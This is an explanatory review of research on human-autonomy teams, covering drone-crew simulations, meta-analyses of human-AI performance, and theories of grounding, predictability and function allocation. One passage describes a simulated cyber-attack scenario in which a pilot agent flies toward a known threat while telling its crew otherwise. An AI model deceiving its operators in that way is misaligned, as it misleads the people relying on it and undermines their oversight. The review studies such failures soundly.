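# Barriers to joint performance in human-autonomy teams

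## Human-autonomy teams and how their performance is measured

A human-autonomy team is a group of people and at least one autonomous agent who depend on each other to reach a shared goal. The agent may be software, a vehicle or a robot, and unlike ordinary equipment, it makes some of its own decisions. Research on these teams is mostly about joint performance, which is how well the whole team does its task rather than how well each member does its part.

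*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a simulator in Arizona in which a crew of three flies one reconnaissance drone. The navigator plans the route and sets limits on speed and altitude. The pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed. The camera operator chooses the camera settings and takes the photographs. The crew communicates by typed message. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes and usually has eleven or twelve targets.

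Each target requires three exchanges, in order. First, the navigator tells the pilot about the next waypoint and its restrictions. The pilot and the camera operator then negotiate an altitude and airspeed that suit the camera. Finally, the camera operator tells the other two whether the photograph is good, so that the aircraft can move on. Nobody can do this alone, because the camera operator relies on the pilot to change altitude, and the pilot relies on the navigator to know where the next target is.

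The US Air Force Research Laboratory built an agent to replace the pilot, a program modelled on human cognition with about 2,400 if-then rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. Besides flying the aircraft, the agent has to work out from a message which target comes next, notice when it lacks a restriction and ask for it, and choose an altitude that works for the camera and stays within the navigator's limits. Good pilots also send information before anyone asks for it, which researchers call pushing, while requesting it from others is called pulling. The two people on the team now also have to phrase messages that the agent can interpret (the researchers gave them templates) and guess what it will do when nobody is instructing it.

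### Automation and autonomy

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, distinguish automation from autonomy mainly by authority. Automation does a narrow job that a designer specified in advance, and does not control the contexts in which it operates. Autonomy can respond to situations its designers did not foresee and has some authority to direct its own actions. In their example, a pilot sets an autopilot's heading much as one picks a floor in a lift, but would be very reluctant to fly a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot can easily check what the autopilot does, whereas relying on a wingman means giving up control and trusting that help will come in circumstances nobody specified in advance.

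The distinction between automation and autonomy is hard to maintain. Lyons and colleagues concede that, since machines are deterministic algorithms, it lies "in the eye of the human beholder". The same machine is automation to an engineer who can predict its every action and an agent with aims to a newcomer. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee for the US military, treats autonomy as a matter of function, which depends on whom the system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. A spacecraft that shuts itself down into a safe mode after a fault is highly autonomous on that view, but its preset response is automation under Lyons and colleagues' definition. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) adds that "autonomy" can refer to the person's freedom, the machine's, or the degree of independence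 in the relationship between them.

The drone's pilot agent is a borderline case of autonomy. It fills a full crew position and decides for itself when to send a message, which suggests autonomy. But ambiguous wording from its crewmates sometimes made it malfunction, so it had little ability to handle the unforeseen. It seems more useful to ask which decisions an agent makes, and under what conditions, than whether it is autonomous.

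Definitions of the team vary too. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) requires at least one person and one agent who coordinate interdependently over time. O'Neill, in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*, requires interdependence and an agent with a distinct role and some agency. Lyons and colleagues require agency, communication, a way for the person to understand the agent's intent, shared mental models, and interdependence. All three definitions include interdependence, which excludes equipment that a person simply relies on. The National Academies point out that a soldier relies heavily on a helmet and a map without forming a team with them.

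Hughes and Habli examined 53 experiments and found that nearly half of the "teammate" literature studies something closer to an assistant, with one person and one machine working in sequence and the person always starting the action, according to *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026). Findings from such pairs may not carry over to the drone crew, where the pilot agent can hold up two people.

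### Teammate or tool

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement over the word "teammate" to the computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined the computer as a colleague that joins in decisions, and Douglas Engelbart, who thought of it as a tool that extends human ability.

Some people prefer "tool" to "teammate" because they worry about what "teammate" leads users to expect. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, whose case the National Academies set out, argues that the word will mislead and disappoint users. He would rather speak of "supertools" or "active appliances", terms that make clear that the machine serves a person's goals and the person stays in control. Oren Etzioni, another computer scientist, objects in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team* that calling a machine a partner anthropomorphizes it, when only its answers matter. *What Makes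 a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports another complaint, that talk of collaboration can hide the human labour behind a system or give the machine credit that people earned.

The National Academies committee replies that team membership depends on what a member does, whether it is a person, an animal or a machine. After a condominium collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, rescuers worked with drones and with search dogs, which did not have to search as a person would. A teammate need not resemble a human or have equal authority, and the committee holds that people should stay in charge. Calling a machine a teammate draws attention to matters that a designer of tools can overlook, such as backing each other up and getting information to the right member at the right time. These matter more as the machine becomes more capable. Lyons and colleagues add a psychological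 argument that people have evolved habits of cooperation, and that an agent able to draw on those habits would spare its operator from continually monitoring and second-guessing it.

That last argument also supports the critics, who fear that operators will stop checking a machine that needs checking. Otherwise the two sides differ less than their vocabulary suggests, because both want a person in command. Their remaining disagreement is partly about an empirical question, whether the label makes people work better with the machine. *What's in a Name?* (2026) concludes that adoption of the term has outpaced the evidence for it. Users are also split. In one set of interviews that Lyons and colleagues review, about a third of workers regarded the "intelligent" technology they used as a teammate, while *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports a tendency to see AI as a subordinate. Choosing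 a label does little to solve the problem of joint performance. If the camera operator cannot get a photograph until the pilot agent descends, the two have to coordinate, whatever the agent is called.

### What the operator perceives, expects and accepts

Four concepts describe the human side of that coordination. The best established is situation awareness, for which the National Academies use Mica Endsley's definition from 1988. It has three levels:

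- **Perception:** the camera operator sees that the aircraft is at 2,500 feet.
- **Comprehension:** the camera operator grasps that this is too high for the current zoom.
- **Projection:** the camera operator foresees that, at this speed, the aircraft will leave the target area before it can descend.

A person can have the lower levels of situation awareness without the higher ones. Each team member also needs the awareness that their own job demands. If a pilot needs to know about a new restriction, it is not enough for the navigator to know. Endsley found 47 studies, in military aviation and other fields, in which situation awareness predicted performance, but this count does not show how often it failed to do so.

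A mental model, a person's working idea of how the agent behaves, changes more slowly. The person uses it to predict what the agent will do. Suppose the camera operator believes the pilot agent always waits for confirmation of a good photograph. If the agent actually leaves as soon as the navigator names the next target, the camera operator may read every instrument correctly and still miss the photograph.

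Workload is the mental demand that a task places on the operator. The drone researchers measured it with a slightly modified NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate mental, physical and time demands, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. Giving a task to an agent does not necessarily reduce total workload. For example, a navigator may have to send the same waypoint three times before the agent interprets it correctly, which adds work that would not arise with a human pilot.

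People can rely on an agent wrongly in two ways, by accepting its advice when it is wrong (misuse) or rejecting its advice when it is right (disuse). One scenario in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* simulates a cyber-attack in which the pilot agent flies the aircraft to a known threat while claiming otherwise. A crew that acts on the claim commits misuse. It would be disuse if the camera operator insisted on an altitude after the agent correctly warned that it broke the navigator's limit. A remedy for one can worsen the other. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* notes that transparency, meaning how far the agent shows its state, intentions and reasons, can make people more likely to accept advice whether or not it is correct.

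### Measures of joint performance

The drone studies use several measures. The mission score starts at 1,000 points, and the crew loses points for time spent in warning or alarm states, for missed targets and for a low rate of good photographs per minute, which carries the most weight. The score for efficiency per target also starts at 1,000, and the crew loses one point for every second inside the target area and 200 points for a bad or missed photograph.

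Both of these record outcomes. To see how a crew arrives at them, Cooke and colleagues time the three exchanges at each target and compute a coordination score:

$$\kappa = \frac{t_F - t_I}{t_F - t_N}$$

Here *t<sub>I</sub>* is when the navigator passes on the information, *t<sub>N</sub>* is when the pilot and camera operator negotiate, and *t<sub>F</sub>* is when feedback on the photograph is given. If information comes at 0 seconds, negotiation at 60 and feedback at 90, the score is 90/30, or 3. A score below 1 means that the negotiation came before the information it should have been based on. Above 1, differences in the score reflect different timing, not better or worse coordination. The researchers look at how the score changes from target to target, since a crew can be too erratic or too rigid.

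Quality needs a human judge, so experimenters rated each target from 1 to 5 on whether the right information reached the right person in time and clearly enough to need no repetition. Two experimenters rated the same crews in the main experiment, and their agreement was only fair, at 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences in these ratings therefore deserve little weight.

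The remaining measure is the crew's response to surprises, called roadblocks, such as a new target that appears in mid-mission. The share of roadblocks the crew overcomes serves as an index of the team's situation awareness. A raw count would mislead because the aircraft's position triggers each roadblock, so slow crews meet fewer of them. In an earlier experiment, the roadblocks were breakdowns in communication, which went largely unnoticed because people who exchange typed messages are used to waiting for a reply. The researchers dropped the measure from that analysis.

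A team can do well on one of these measures and badly on another because each depends on different things. A crew that spends a long time on each target loses efficiency points, but it can recover part of its mission score by avoiding alarms. Crews with the pilot agent matched novice human crews on mission score but processed targets less efficiently. Because surprises are rare, a crew that handles them poorly may still score reasonably well on an ordinary mission. Low workload may mean that the agent is helping or that the operator has not noticed a problem.

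A member's individual score is an even weaker guide to the team's score. The pilot agent averaged 889 points out of 1,000 on its individual task with simple software partners, and 608 with people. *Measurement and Manipulation in Human-Agent Teams* notes that comparing results between laboratories is even harder because many developers use their own measures.

### Baselines

A team's score means little without a baseline, and four are commonly used. Comparison with an all-human team shows what changes when an agent takes over a human role. Comparison with an expert team shows how much room for improvement the task leaves. Comparison with the person alone and the machine alone shows whether combining them is worthwhile.

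Different baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same result. A mixed crew that only matches novices would help a commander who has no pilots to spare but would disappoint one who has experienced pilots available. The "expert" crews of Cooke and colleagues had only one expert, an experimenter in the pilot's seat who followed a script for asking the right questions at the right time. The other two members were ordinary participants. These crews show how much one well-coordinated member can help a team, and a crew of three professionals might do better. Human crews in this simulator usually stop improving after about four missions, so an earlier comparison may make the agent look better relative to them than it would after more practice.

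The solo baselines fit some tasks better than others. A person or a machine can read a scan or check a forecast alone. But the drone task has three jobs, so the closest equivalent to a machine-only baseline is an agent that flies the drone while software does the other two jobs.

### Three barriers and the evidence on them

The National Academies committee thinks a human-autonomy team will outperform either party working alone only if people can understand and predict the agent, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its output, and exert control over it in time. Three obstacles make this difficult. The first is language. Typed or spoken English is ambiguous, and an agent may misread an instruction or answer correctly but too late. The second is the operator's poor understanding of what the agent is doing and what it will do next. The third is the division of control,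 where problems may come from how functions are split between operator and agent or from handing a task from one to the other. These obstacles interact, since an operator who has misunderstood the agent will also take over from it at the wrong time.

The evidence on these barriers comes mainly from controlled experiments, military trials and accident investigations. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause, and there are a fair number of them. The review reported in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schelble, Barron and colleagues, 2020) found 76 empirical articles that met its criteria. Some are Wizard of Oz studies, in which a hidden person plays the machine. These can test how people act when they believe they are dealing with an agent, but the hidden person may understand more than a real agent would. Participants in experiments are often students who meet for a day. The National Academies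 note that research on teams in general has concentrated on groups that work together for hours, mostly in one place and with fixed roles. Military trials are closer to real work, with trained operators and several vehicles, but they rarely allow clean laboratory comparisons. Accident investigations reconstruct real failures in great detail, but because they start from cases that ended badly, they cannot show how often the same arrangement of people and machines worked without incident.

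## Whether mixed teams outperform people or machines alone

People usually do better with a machine's help than without it, but the pair usually does worse than the better of the two would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many experiments. They searched three research databases and found 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept the 74 that described an original experiment and gave scores for the person alone, the machine alone and the two together, with enough detail to calculate how widely the scores varied. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 separate comparisons.

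Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues compared them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. On average, combinations did better than the person alone by 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large gain, but worse than the better partner alone by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), a small loss. The researchers therefore found "augmentation", their term for a gain over the person alone, but not "synergy", a gain over both partners.

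The average gain of 0.64 over the person alone is probably somewhat too high. Small experiments tended to report larger gains, which may mean that those with weaker results went unpublished. The synergy results showed no such pattern, but the bar for synergy may be slightly too high. That bar is the better partner's score, and when the two partners are about equally good, luck helps decide which one scores higher. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so neither average reliably predicts how a particular pairing will perform.

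### How a team can beat the person and lose to the machine

Suppose an operator has to classify 100 radar contacts as hostile or harmless. The operator alone gets 60 right, and the machine alone gets 80 right. When they work together, the machine recommends an answer and the operator makes the final decision, with these invented results:

| | Operator accepts | Operator overrules |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right (80 contacts) | 68 right | 12 wrong |
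| Machine wrong (20 contacts) | 14 wrong | 6 right |

The team gets 68 + 6 = 74 right, which is 14 more than the operator alone and 6 fewer than the machine alone. Accepting 14 of the machine's errors is misuse, and rejecting 12 of its right answers is disuse.

This operator has some ability to tell good advice from bad, having overruled 30% of the machine's errors and only 15% of its right answers. It isn't enough, because the machine offers four times as many right answers to spoil as errors to correct. If the machine is right with probability *p*, the team beats it only when

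$$\frac{a}{b} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where *a* is the share of the machine's errors that the operator corrects and *b* is the share of its right answers that the operator spoils. With a machine that is right 80% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 4, and here it is 2. With a machine that is right 95% of the time, it has to exceed 19. So an operator who is no worse at judging advice than before can turn from a help into a hindrance simply because the machine has improved.

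Vaccaro and colleagues cite a real example of each outcome, both from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the machine with 73%, but together they reached only 69%. On bird photographs, people were 81% accurate and the machine was again 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Since the machine was equally accurate on both tasks, the ratio to beat was the same, about 2.7. People exceeded it only on the bird photographs, the task they were good at. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well are also better at judging when to trust the machine's advice.

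The pooled results fit that explanation. Mixed teams outperformed the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better than the machine, but did worse than the machine alone by 0.54 when the machine was better.

### Deciding and creating

The type of task mattered too. Combinations scored 0.27 lower than the better partner alone when participants chose between fixed options, but 0.19 higher when they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain is based on only 34 comparisons and could be zero (interval −0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

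Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally between people and machines than decision-making does. A person can supply the idea for an illustration and leave the machine to fill in routine detail. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and the person then picked an answer. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to person and machine in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but this estimate is far too uncertain to rely on.

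### Replies and newer results

The most direct challenge is that the experiments gave participants little chance to learn when the machine fails. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, recoded all 74 papers and found that the typical study consisted of one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no indication of which answers had been right. In the ten papers that included conditions with feedback, the combination tended to do slightly better than the better partner (0.12) when feedback was given, against a loss of 0.17 without feedback. The difference was larger when the machine also explained its advice, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without.

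This objection is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. No experiment varied feedback alone, and the gain with both feedback and explanations comes from 24 comparisons. If Berger and colleagues are right, the pooled loss applies to newcomers and overstates the problem for operators who have worked with one machine for months.

Newer data suggest that the loss is not limited to older technology. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022–23, which could mean that the loss was disappearing. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments on generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. In these newer data, however, combinations still did worse than the better partner alone, by 0.35,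 although they did better than the person alone, by 0.53. Excluding eight outlying experiments reduces the loss to 0.20.

Only 54 of the experiments in the update measured the machine alone, so most of this literature cannot show whether the combination did worse than the machine. The update also suggests that results differ between decision and creative tasks partly because of relative skill, since AI far outperformed people on decisions but was about level with them on creative tasks. Combinations did better when the person and machine handled different parts of the work, but this is only a correlation, and Vaccaro and colleagues say it needs to be tested in controlled experiments.

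Conversation may help where one-way advice does not. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people answering questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Alone, people got 55.5% right and the language model GPT-4o got 71%. People who could converse with GPT-4o did better than either. Even Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% alone, raised people's accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

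Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received advice and explanations but could not reply. Those teams also beat both partners on average. But on every question the machine got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The teams achieved only 21–38% of the gain possible for someone who always knew which partner to believe. In the radar example, an operator who always knew this, and who alone could correctly classify 12 of the 20 cases the machine got wrong, would score 92.

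GPT-4o is now an old model, and multiple-choice questions allow time for discussion. But the result shows that a mixed team does not always perform worse than its better member, even when that member is the machine.

### Teams of three under time pressure

Advising one person is quite different from working in a team whose members depend on each other. McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, tested such a team with NeoCITIES, a simulation of emergency response in a fictional city. Three players control the hazardous-materials, police and fire services, each with three kinds of vehicle or specialist. A tanker collision, for example, needs a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. Many events require vehicles to arrive in a particular order, and every event expires if the team is too slow.

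There were ten teams of each type: three people, two people and an agent, one person and two agents, and three agents. The 60 human players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and played five rounds of five minutes. The agents had learned the game by trial and error over 200,000 simulated rounds. People could chat with each other, but the agents could not communicate.

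Teams of agents scored highest, followed by mixed teams, which scored 17% lower but about twice as high as all-human teams. As in the pooled experiments, the combination fell between a weaker human baseline and a stronger machine one. Much of the difference must come from skill at the game, since the people played for 25 minutes and the agents for 200,000 rounds. The agents had also trained only with copies of themselves, so their inexperience with human partners could explain some of the 17% gap.

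Teams with one person and teams with two had nearly the same scores, which is odd if each additional person lowers the score. One possible reason is that an agent always ran the hazardous-materials service in mixed teams, so only the all-human teams had a person in that role. McNeese and colleagues argue that this makes no difference because the roles carry equal responsibility. But the service controls the chemical truck, one of the slowest vehicles, and sending it late may lower the score more than sending a fire truck late.

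The all-human teams performed worst, yet their players rated their shared understanding and teamwork highest. They averaged 74.8 on a 100-point questionnaire, compared with 43.8 and 43.0 for the mixed teams. McNeese and colleagues put the drop at 58% in their abstract, but these scores imply about 42%.

By contrast, O'Neill and colleagues found in their 2020 review of 76 studies that mixed teams tended to do worse than all-human ones. This seems to contradict both the NeoCITIES result and the finding that machines help people. But most of the experiments pooled for that finding gave a person an extra adviser, whereas O'Neill's mixed teams have an agent in a role that a person could have filled. An agent can be useful as an addition and still be a poor replacement. In NeoCITIES, the agent was far better at the job than the person it replaced, and the job could be done without talking. Many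 earlier agents, including the one in the drone crews, had neither advantage.

*Team cognition in remote maritime operations* also describes mixed teams as worse at coordinating their awareness of a situation and slower to reorganise when something new happens. It bases this on studies of remotely piloted aircraft, so it adds little independent support.

O'Neill also found that training members to work as a team consistently improved results, and that the quality of communication mattered more reliably than its quantity. Agents were no more useful on difficult tasks than on easy ones. Almost all of these findings come from simulated tasks with little at stake.

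### Product design at Procter & Gamble

The most encouraging result comes from *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026), a field experiment in which 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble developed ideas for real product problems. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with a colleague, and with or without generative AI. Individuals with AI matched the performance of two-person teams without it. Teams with AI did best of all, according to *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026). Research staff leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards commercial ones when they worked without AI, but both groups produced more balanced work with it.

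None of the experiment's four groups had AI working alone, so the experiment shows augmentation but cannot test for synergy. However, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that AI mainly improved the ideas people generated, while human judgement remained valuable for choosing between them, which suggests that people contributed something.

Product design also gives people room to use that judgement. Someone who asks for ten ideas can discard nine, and reading a bad one takes only a minute. The people at Procter & Gamble decided when to consult the AI and what to keep, and nobody had to wait for it to act before doing their own part. In NeoCITIES, an event may expire while someone checks what a teammate is doing, and a truck sent to the wrong place is unavailable where it is needed. A control team also has to coordinate with its agent continually, even at inconvenient moments. Success in product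 design is therefore weak evidence that the same technology would improve a drone crew's performance.

### Believing that a teammate is artificial

Some of the loss in mixed teams could come from what people believe about the agent, regardless of its abilities. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025) tested this in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, using a virtual spacecraft that three pilots steer through rings. One pilot controls left and right, one controls up and down, and one controls the speed. In 12 teams, the speed pilot was presented as an advanced AI called "Alice" but was really an expert experimenter with a disguised voice. Ten other teams had three ordinary participants.

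The teams with Alice passed through significantly fewer rings, despite including an expert. The difference was reliable only on the harder rings. The other two pilots made more control movements and spoke less when they flew with Alice. Their trust in Alice rose over three sessions, but the performance gap did not close. Less talking can't fully explain the gap, which was just as clear in trials where nobody was allowed to speak.

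The experiment does not isolate the effect of belief, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to it. Qin and colleagues ran the two kinds of team in separate phases instead of assigning people at random. Alice flew with a keyboard and an ordinary monitor, while the human speed pilots wore headsets. An expert may also fly in a way that novices find hard to follow. A cleaner test would use the same hidden pilot and equipment for every team and change only what participants are told.

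Other work on belief mostly concerns attitudes. A 2023 study by Dennis and colleagues, described in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026), found people as willing to work with AI team members as with human ones, but *From testbeds to high-stakes work* reports that people often find work with AI less meaningful and motivating. Neither result settles how well mixed teams perform. Work by Bibyk and colleagues, summarised in *Teamwork in human-machine teaming*, comes closer to a mechanism. It suggests that what people believe an agent can do may restrict how the team communicates, to the team's detriment. For example, an operator who assumes that an agent cannot handle a complicated request may never make one.

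### Why a score rarely identifies the cause

About 85% of the comparisons in the 2024 meta-analysis involve choosing between fixed options, and in over 95% of the systems a person made the final choice after seeing the machine's output. The meta-analysis also excluded any task that a person or a machine could not do alone, which rules out many of the tasks that require a team, such as the drone crew's. The loss of 0.23 is therefore good evidence about how people perform with a machine's advice, but only indirect evidence about teams whose members have to coordinate their actions.

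In dangerous work, average accuracy can also hide the few severe errors that matter most. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it may be worth keeping a person who prevents such errors, even if that person slightly lowers the average.

Even a well-measured loss can have several possible causes. In the radar example, the operator turned 12 right answers into wrong ones. Perhaps the machine's messages were ambiguous, the operator did not know which contacts the machine classifies well, or the fault lay in a rule that let the operator make the final decision on every contact. The team scores 74 in each case. To tell these causes apart, an experiment must change one and hold the others constant, or at least measure how the partners interact. O'Neill found that 70 of the 76 studies measured performance, but only 15 measured coordination and six measured shared mental models.

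## Why language, understanding and control should limit a team

To tell whether language, understanding or control is holding a team back, an experimenter needs a theory of how each one limits performance. All three theories are older than current AI. The theory for language comes from research on ordinary conversation, the one for understanding from research on how people coordinate, and the one for control from research on process plants and flight decks.

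### Language: words alone do not create shared knowledge

To act together, people need common ground, which is what they know and know that they share (Clark and Brennan, 1991, *Grounding in Communication*). Saying something does not make it common ground, because the listener may have missed or misunderstood it. Speaker and listener therefore have to establish that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose, a process Clark and Brennan call grounding. Grounding takes effort, and some media make it harder than others. A team with a poor medium must either work harder at grounding or act with less common ground.

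Each contribution to a conversation has two phases. First, one person presents an utterance. The other then accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. When the utterance ends, the listener is in one of four states:

- State 0: the listener did not notice any utterance.
- State 1: the listener noticed it but did not hear it correctly.
- State 2: the listener heard the words correctly but did not understand what the speaker meant.
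- State 3: the listener understood.

Suppose a drone is halfway between two bridges and has photographed a truck at each, the northern one more recently. Its operator is looking at the picture of the southern truck and types, "Check the truck by the bridge again, then hold." This crew always uses "hold" to mean circling at the current altitude, so that word is unambiguous. The agent receives every word, but takes "the truck" to mean the one it photographed last, and replies "Acknowledged". The operator assumes from this reply that the agent is in state 3 and turns to another job, but the agent is only in state 2. Four minutes later, the drone sends a picture of the wrong truck, and it is now eight minutes away from the southern one.

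The order was ambiguous, but people often recover from ambiguous wording. It went wrong in the acceptance phase, when both parties moved on after a reply that showed only that the message had arrived, though a clarifying question would have taken a few seconds.

To confirm the order usefully, the agent needed to describe the truck differently, for example as "the truck at the north bridge", because repeating the order word for word would have repeated the ambiguity. Clark and Brennan list alternative descriptions among the usual ways to check what someone is referring to. Another way is to give an instruction in instalments. In one of their examples, an expert helping a novice assemble a pump mentions "the small blue cap we talked about before", waits for a "yeah", and then explains where it goes.

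Word-for-word repetition is useful when the exact content matters. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. Military crews also read back headings, altitudes and grid references, because a number with a wrong digit still looks valid.

The fixed phrase "roger" confirms that a message has arrived, and "over" marks the end of a turn on a channel where only one party can be heard at a time. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, describe an army exercise in which an important event appeared on a shared display, but the brigade commander could not tell whether a staff officer had seen it and had to call to find out. They say that phrases such as "roger that" serve the same purpose as that call in noisy, confusing places. Such phrases are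 quick and hard to mishear, but they are evidence of state 2 at best.

### What typing costs

Clark and Brennan list eleven costs of grounding. Two fall on the speaker, who has to compose an utterance and produce it, and two fall on the listener, who has to receive and understand it. The other seven fall on both, and come from starting an exchange, delays, badly timed replies, changes of speaker, showing things to each other, mistakes, and repairs.

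Typed conversation makes communication harder in several ways. Typing is slower than speaking, and a typed "okay" may interrupt the other person, whereas a spoken one can be timed precisely. People also find it harder to tell when a turn has ended, and they can't point at things. The main advantage of typing is that recent messages stay on the screen.

When changing speakers takes a lot of time or effort, people try to do more in each turn. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, notes that people who communicate by email or letter confirm understanding in larger instalments than people who talk. For a drone crew, this could mean a long order with three ambiguous parts and a single "Acknowledged" for all of them.

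An older principle of least effort held that speakers should produce brief, complete utterances that listeners can readily understand. Clark and Brennan say people often don't because they are short of time, make mistakes, or may not know enough about the listener. The drone operator's bad order is understandable for the last of these reasons, since the operator had no way of knowing that the agent would choose the most recent truck. People instead try to minimise the work that both parties do together, often by saying something rough and fixing it jointly. This habit works well with a partner who helps with the fixing, but it leads to errors with an agent that never asks for clarification.

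Clark and Brennan argue that people can confirm a message without starting an endless chain of confirmations, because some evidence of understanding needs no further message. A relevant answer or continued attention can show that the listener understood. When an operator tells a drone to turn south, the turn itself is good evidence too, but only if the operator can see it. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004), in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, found that pairs building a puzzle reached a shared understanding more efficiently when they could both see the workspace.

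This theory describes people, so applying it to agents takes an extra step. A current language model can easily ask "Which truck?", so the barrier now depends on whether the agent asks at the right time. That is difficult because the amount of checking needed depends on the purpose. The same order may need little checking when an error would waste a photograph, but more when an error would direct a weapon at the wrong target.

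### Understanding: planning around an agent requires predicting it

Even with perfect messages, an operator often has to act before the agent does. The camera operator in the drone crew sets the zoom before the aircraft reaches the target, but the right zoom depends on the altitude the pilot agent will choose. Klein and colleagues argue that in such interdependent work, people can plan their own actions only if they can accurately predict what others will do.

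Human teammates learn to predict each other through long experience together, and organisations with high turnover use written procedures instead. People also predict a teammate's actions by imagining what they would do themselves, but Klein and colleagues say this usually fails with machines. An operator therefore depends more on the information a machine provides about itself.

Klein and colleagues set four requirements for joint activity. The parties must agree to work together, be predictable to each other, be able to direct each other, and maintain common ground. The agreement, which they call a Basic Compact, is often unspoken and includes a duty to repair misunderstandings and to warn the others before dropping out. The ten challenges in their title are those an agent, or its designers, would have to overcome to meet these requirements.

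Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had reduced the problem to two requirements. Users must be able to see what an agent is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, treat prediction as a separate requirement and match eight of the ten challenges to the resulting three:

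| Requirement | What each party must do | Challenges from the 2004 list |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Show its status and what it knows about the task, team and surroundings, and interpret the others' signals | Reveal status and intentions (5), interpret signals (6), help manage attention (9) |
| Predictability | Act so that others can rely on it when they plan, and take their likely actions into account | Enter into a Basic Compact (1), model the other participants (2), be mutually predictable (3) |
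| Directability | Direct others and accept direction | Be directable (4), negotiate goals (7) |

Challenge 8, a collaborative approach to planning, applies throughout the method. Johnson and colleagues do not directly address Challenge 10, which is to limit the effort that coordination takes.

The requirements apply in both directions, so the pilot agent should also notice when the camera operator is not ready. They also cover messages that are useful but not essential. Johnson and colleagues distinguish "hard" interdependence, where one party cannot do its part without the other, from "soft" interdependence, where help is optional but useful, such as a warning that it has started to rain. They suggest that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft interdependence.

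Team members who have their own part of a task to plan need to predict what an agent will do, even if the agent is very good. A camera operator who cannot predict the agent's choice of altitude may miss the photograph even if that choice is excellent. Airline passengers can arrive safely without predicting what the pilot will do because they have no part of the flying to plan.

Good performance can also hide a growing problem. Klein and colleagues give the example of ice on an aircraft's wings, which makes lift uneven. The automation corrects for this without alerting the crew until it approaches the limit of what it can correct. The crew may then take over too late or unprepared. An alarm set at a fixed threshold tends to sound too early or too late. It would be more useful for the agent to show that it is having difficulty before it fails.

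The argument is strongest where team members' actions depend closely on one another. In the game NeoCITIES, mixed teams outperformed all-human teams even though the agents could not communicate. Poor understanding may still have hurt the mixed teams' performance, but not enough to outweigh the agents' skill.

Klein and colleagues also point out that making an agent more capable, so that it adapts to its operator, may make it harder to predict, and the operator may then be reluctant to adapt to it. Designers can respond by showing the operator more about the agent, for example with a three-level transparency model that covers its current actions, the reasons for them and their expected results. But Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little. They want only as much observability, predictability and directability as the work needs.

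### Control: from the Fitts list to levels of automation

In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air traffic control that compared people with machines in eleven statements. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reproduces them. According to the list, people were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, computing, and doing many things at once.

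Read literally, the list implies that designers should give each function to whichever party does it better. Several entries are now out of date, but the principle could still hold however many of them change.

Later schemes allowed a person and a machine to share a function. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a ten-level scale in 1978. In its best-known form, the person does everything at level 1. At levels 2 to 4, the machine offers a full set of options, a few of them, or just one. At level 5, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At levels 7 to 9, the machine acts first and tells the person afterwards, either always, only when asked, or only if it decides to. At level 10, it acts and ignores the person.

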